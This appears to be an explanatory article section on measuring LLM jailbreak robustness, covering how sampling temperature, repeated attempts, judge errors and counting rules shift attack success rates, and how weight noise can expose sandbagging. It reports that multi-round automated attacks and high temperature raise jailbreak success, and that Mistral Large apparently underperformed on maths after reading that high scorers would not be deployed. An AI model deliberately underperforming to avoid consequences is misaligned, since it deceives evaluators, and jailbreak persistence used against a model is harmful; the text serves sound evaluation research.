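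The attacker's persistence mattered far more in the same tests. Letting an automated attacker continue the conversation for up to five rounds raised the attack success rate against the most resistant model from 53.3% to 95.9%, with the model's temperature still at zero.

In Larsen's tests, the models fully complied least often at temperature 1, in 3.0% of responses, but their decisions on individual requests varied most at that temperature. Larsen suggests that some high-temperature responses may have been too incoherent to count as compliance.

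The average rate of harmful responses can stay the same while more requests produce at least one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, tested two Llama 2 models on 100 harmful requests under 49 combinations of sampling settings, drawing 49 responses per request under each combination. The average chance that a response was harmful stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one harmful response in 49 rose with temperature.

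Suppose that at a low temperature, 20 out of 100 requests always produce a harmful answer and the other 80 never do. At a higher temperature, the first 20 produce one 60% of the time and the other 80 produce one 10% of the time. The average rate of harmful answers is 20% at both temperatures. But with 49 attempts per request, the expected share of requests that produce at least one harmful answer rises from 20% at the low temperature to 99.5% at the higher one.

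Chouldechova and colleagues found the same kind of change in the real models. At higher temperatures, the failure probability fell for many requests, but fewer requests had a failure probability of practically zero. These changes roughly cancelled out for an attacker with one attempt, but the higher temperature clearly helped an attacker who could keep trying.

In one case, single-attempt success also rose sharply. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, found that a fixed attack on Llama-2-7B succeeded on 1 of 50 requests (2%) at temperature 0 and 10 of 50 (20%) at temperature 1. This increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The attack almost always failed at temperature 0, so sampling had little room to lower its success rate.

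Park and colleagues mainly studied the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. They compared the default setting with five system prompts that described personalities, such as a conscientious or an anxious one. None of the five mentioned safety, but at temperature 0 the success rate of the same attack ranged from 2% to 58%. These differences narrowed as temperature rose. Another attack succeeded 16% to 18% of the time with every system prompt at temperature 0, and the differences between prompts grew with temperature.

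The two results fit the first section's example of two candidate words. In that example, sampling masked part of a change in the most probable word but revealed a smaller shift that greedy decoding hid. Testing at a single temperature can therefore miss some or all of the effect.

### Failures that judges and counting rules create

Most of these tests generate too many responses for people to read, so a program has to decide which ones are harmful. The simplest programs look for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count every response without one as a successful attack, even if it is off topic or makes no sense. For one type of attack, Nguyen and colleagues measured an average success rate of 96.0% when they checked for refusal phrases and 2.7% when a language model judged the responses.

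Park and colleagues checked both kinds of judge on 100 responses against the majority verdict of three experts. The keyword judge wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless responses, and GPT-4 wrongly flagged 5%. Each missed 13% of the harmful ones.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors on the average result:

measured rate = (share of harmful responses flagged) · (true rate) + (share of harmless responses flagged) · (1 − true rate).

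If 2% of attacks truly succeeded, the error rates that Park and colleagues found would produce a measured success rate of about 6% with GPT-4 as the judge and 54% with keyword matching. When successful attacks are rare, even a fairly accurate judge can produce more false successes than true ones.

A judge can also make two equally safe systems look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against both systems, and the judge correctly classifies about 80% of the responses from each. But it flags 76% of the harmful and 16% of the harmless responses from one system, and 90% and 30% of those from the other, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%.

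Repeated sampling makes a false alarm much more likely if one flagged response counts as a success. If a judge has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each refusal as harmful, a model that refuses 100 times has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. This may help explain why the test by Nguyen and colleagues, which sampled 100 responses per request, gave a success rate of 100% when keywords were used to judge the responses, twice the rate with the language-model judge.

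The rule for combining several runs can change the result completely. The table assumes ten independent runs.

| Success rate per run | At least one of ten | At least six of ten | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 65% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 38% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 100% | 99.8% | 35% |

Each rule suits a different purpose. If a single harmful answer would do serious damage, the system fails if even one attack attempt in ten succeeds. A researcher who wants to know whether an attack works reliably needs a stricter rule for counting the attack as a success.

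Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison that reported a success rate of 89% for one attack and 31% for another. The first attack had 392 attempts at each request, and the second had only one. An attack that succeeds on a request 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. A better comparison would give both attacks the same number of attempts.

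They also tested repeated sampling without any attack, drawing 50 responses from Llama 2 7B at a temperature of 2.0 to each of 160 requests from another study. The success rate was 83%, close to the 88% that the other study had reported for its best attack, though the two studies used different judges. But some of the supposedly harmful requests did not ask for anything forbidden. Of the ten about political activities, only one would clearly have led to a violation of the policy they were meant to test. A model can therefore fail such a test by giving an acceptable answer.

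### A judge that changes its mind

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) studied what happens when the judge's verdicts are random. They tested four attacks on five models, counting an attack as successful either after a single "harmful" verdict or only after ten in a row. The stricter rule lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points, and they conclude that single-verdict tests overstate success by that much.

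Setting the judge's temperature to zero eliminated the drop, so randomness in the judge caused all of it. The drop isn't evidence that the attacks themselves worked only some of the time. Changing the attacked model's temperature shifted the results by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction.

The study compared the judge's verdicts with one another but not with human labels, so it doesn't show how many responses were truly harmful or whether the single-verdict figure is too high. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row can make the success rate too low, because a judge that recognizes a harmful response 95% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time.

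The study's largest effect was of this kind. Under the strict rule, which required ten verdicts, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 cut the measured success of one attack from 86% to 32%. The paper's list of contributions describes this as a noisy judge inflating success by up to 54 points, but the results show a 54-point fall.

The case for inflation is stronger when an attack uses the judge to search for a successful prompt. One of the four attacks tries up to 10,000 candidates and normally stops at the first one whose response the judge labels harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, the search will nearly always find a false success before it runs out of candidates, and counting that verdict as the final result would report a failure that never happened. When Monteuuis and colleagues required ten harmful verdicts during the search, success in the later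 ten-verdict test rose by 12 to 30 points, because the search no longer stopped at borderline responses.

These numbers are imprecise. According to the discussion of the results, the evaluation set had only ten prompts. With five runs for each, 86% would be 43 successes out of 50. The margins of error in the appendix are calculated for 1,000 prompts, so they would be about ten times too narrow if the set had only ten. The study is good evidence that a judge's settings can matter greatly, but not of the exact size of the effect.

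### Noise that exposes hidden ability

A model can also distort a test result by performing below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer might train the model to hide a dangerous ability, or the model might underperform because it has information that a high score would have unwelcome consequences. Noise is useful in such tests because it may disrupt the underperformance more than the ability itself.

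Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added Gaussian noise to models' weights and repeated the test at about 100 noise levels, with five sets of random numbers. They then calculated

improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise.

Noise mostly lowered the scores of models that were performing normally, and their ratios were between 1.00 and 1.14. The ratios ranged from 1.18 to 10.3 for models that had been made to underperform. Some of these were instructed to answer incorrectly, and others were "password-locked", or trained to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. A simple classifier that used only the ratio identified underperforming models with 96% accuracy, even when its training data had not included the model under test.

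Mistral Large underperformed without being instructed to. It was supposed to do its best on school mathematics problems, but came across a note saying that a model that scored too well would not be deployed. It solved 66.6% of 30 problems without noise. Two versions with added noise solved all 30, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the note.

The ratio can exaggerate how much ability the noise has uncovered. A ratio of 10.3 is possible only if the original score was below 10%. On multiple-choice questions with four options, noise that only made such a model guess at random would raise its score to about 25%. The mathematics results are better evidence, because random guessing seldom produces the right number. Each ratio also uses the best of about 500 noisy versions, so chance raises it even if the model has no hidden ability.

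A tougher test produced much weaker results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. One team built five models, made two of them underperform on some tasks, and tried to hide which two. The other team had to find them. It classified only one of the five models correctly at first, and two after it was allowed to train the models.

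Taylor and colleagues tried weight noise after the game, when they already knew the answers. The improvement ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where a model was underperforming and 1.038 on tasks where it was not, with standard deviations of 0.116 and 0.076. If the ratios follow bell-shaped distributions, a random task with underperformance would have a higher ratio than a random task without it only about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Noise also improved some scores on tasks without underperformance, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been underperforming.

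Several differences between the two studies could explain the gap. Taylor and colleagues also saw noise roughly double the scores of models that had only been told to underperform. But Tice and colleagues got ratios of 3.1 and 5.0 from models trained to underperform, so training alone does not make the method fail. The team in the auditing game deliberately made detection difficult, for example by training one model to reproduce a weaker model's output probabilities. Noise may disrupt this kind of underperformance less.

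Training on one correct demonstration of a task worked better than noise. It restored both underperforming models to full performance on the tasks where they had hidden their ability, but it also raised some honest models' scores by about 10 percentage points. It is therefore more useful for measuring a model's ability than for proving that the model was hiding it. Evaluators who have no correct demonstration can still use noise, but a model's failure to improve under noise is weak evidence that it has no hidden ability.

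### What a test report needs to state

Safety tests should use the temperature and other sampling settings that users will have. Monteuuis and colleagues consider the attacked model's temperature less important to report, because it did not change how the attacks ranked. But Park and colleagues found that attack success rose tenfold with temperature, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that temperature had a large effect when attackers had many attempts. If users can choose the temperature, a test at one setting isn't enough.

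The report also needs the number of runs per request, whether each run used fresh random numbers, and the rule for counting a success. Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving competing attacks the same number of responses and reporting how failures accumulate over repeated attempts. Publishing the results of each run would let readers count successes by a different rule.

Readers need to know which model acted as the judge, its instructions, its temperature and how many verdicts it gave per response. A temperature of zero makes verdicts more repeatable, but the judge can still make the same mistake every time. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend checking judges' errors separately for each system and type of attack. Missed harmful responses also raise the upper bound on the failure rate. If the judge misses 13% of them, 300 runs with no detected failures put the true rate below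 about 1.15% instead of 1%.

An upper bound should also account for the number of requests tested. If 100 requests each get 300 runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that any given request's failure rate is below 1%, but not that all 100 rates are. That would take about 760 such runs per request. Even then, if a request's failure rate were just under 1%, someone who tried it 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.
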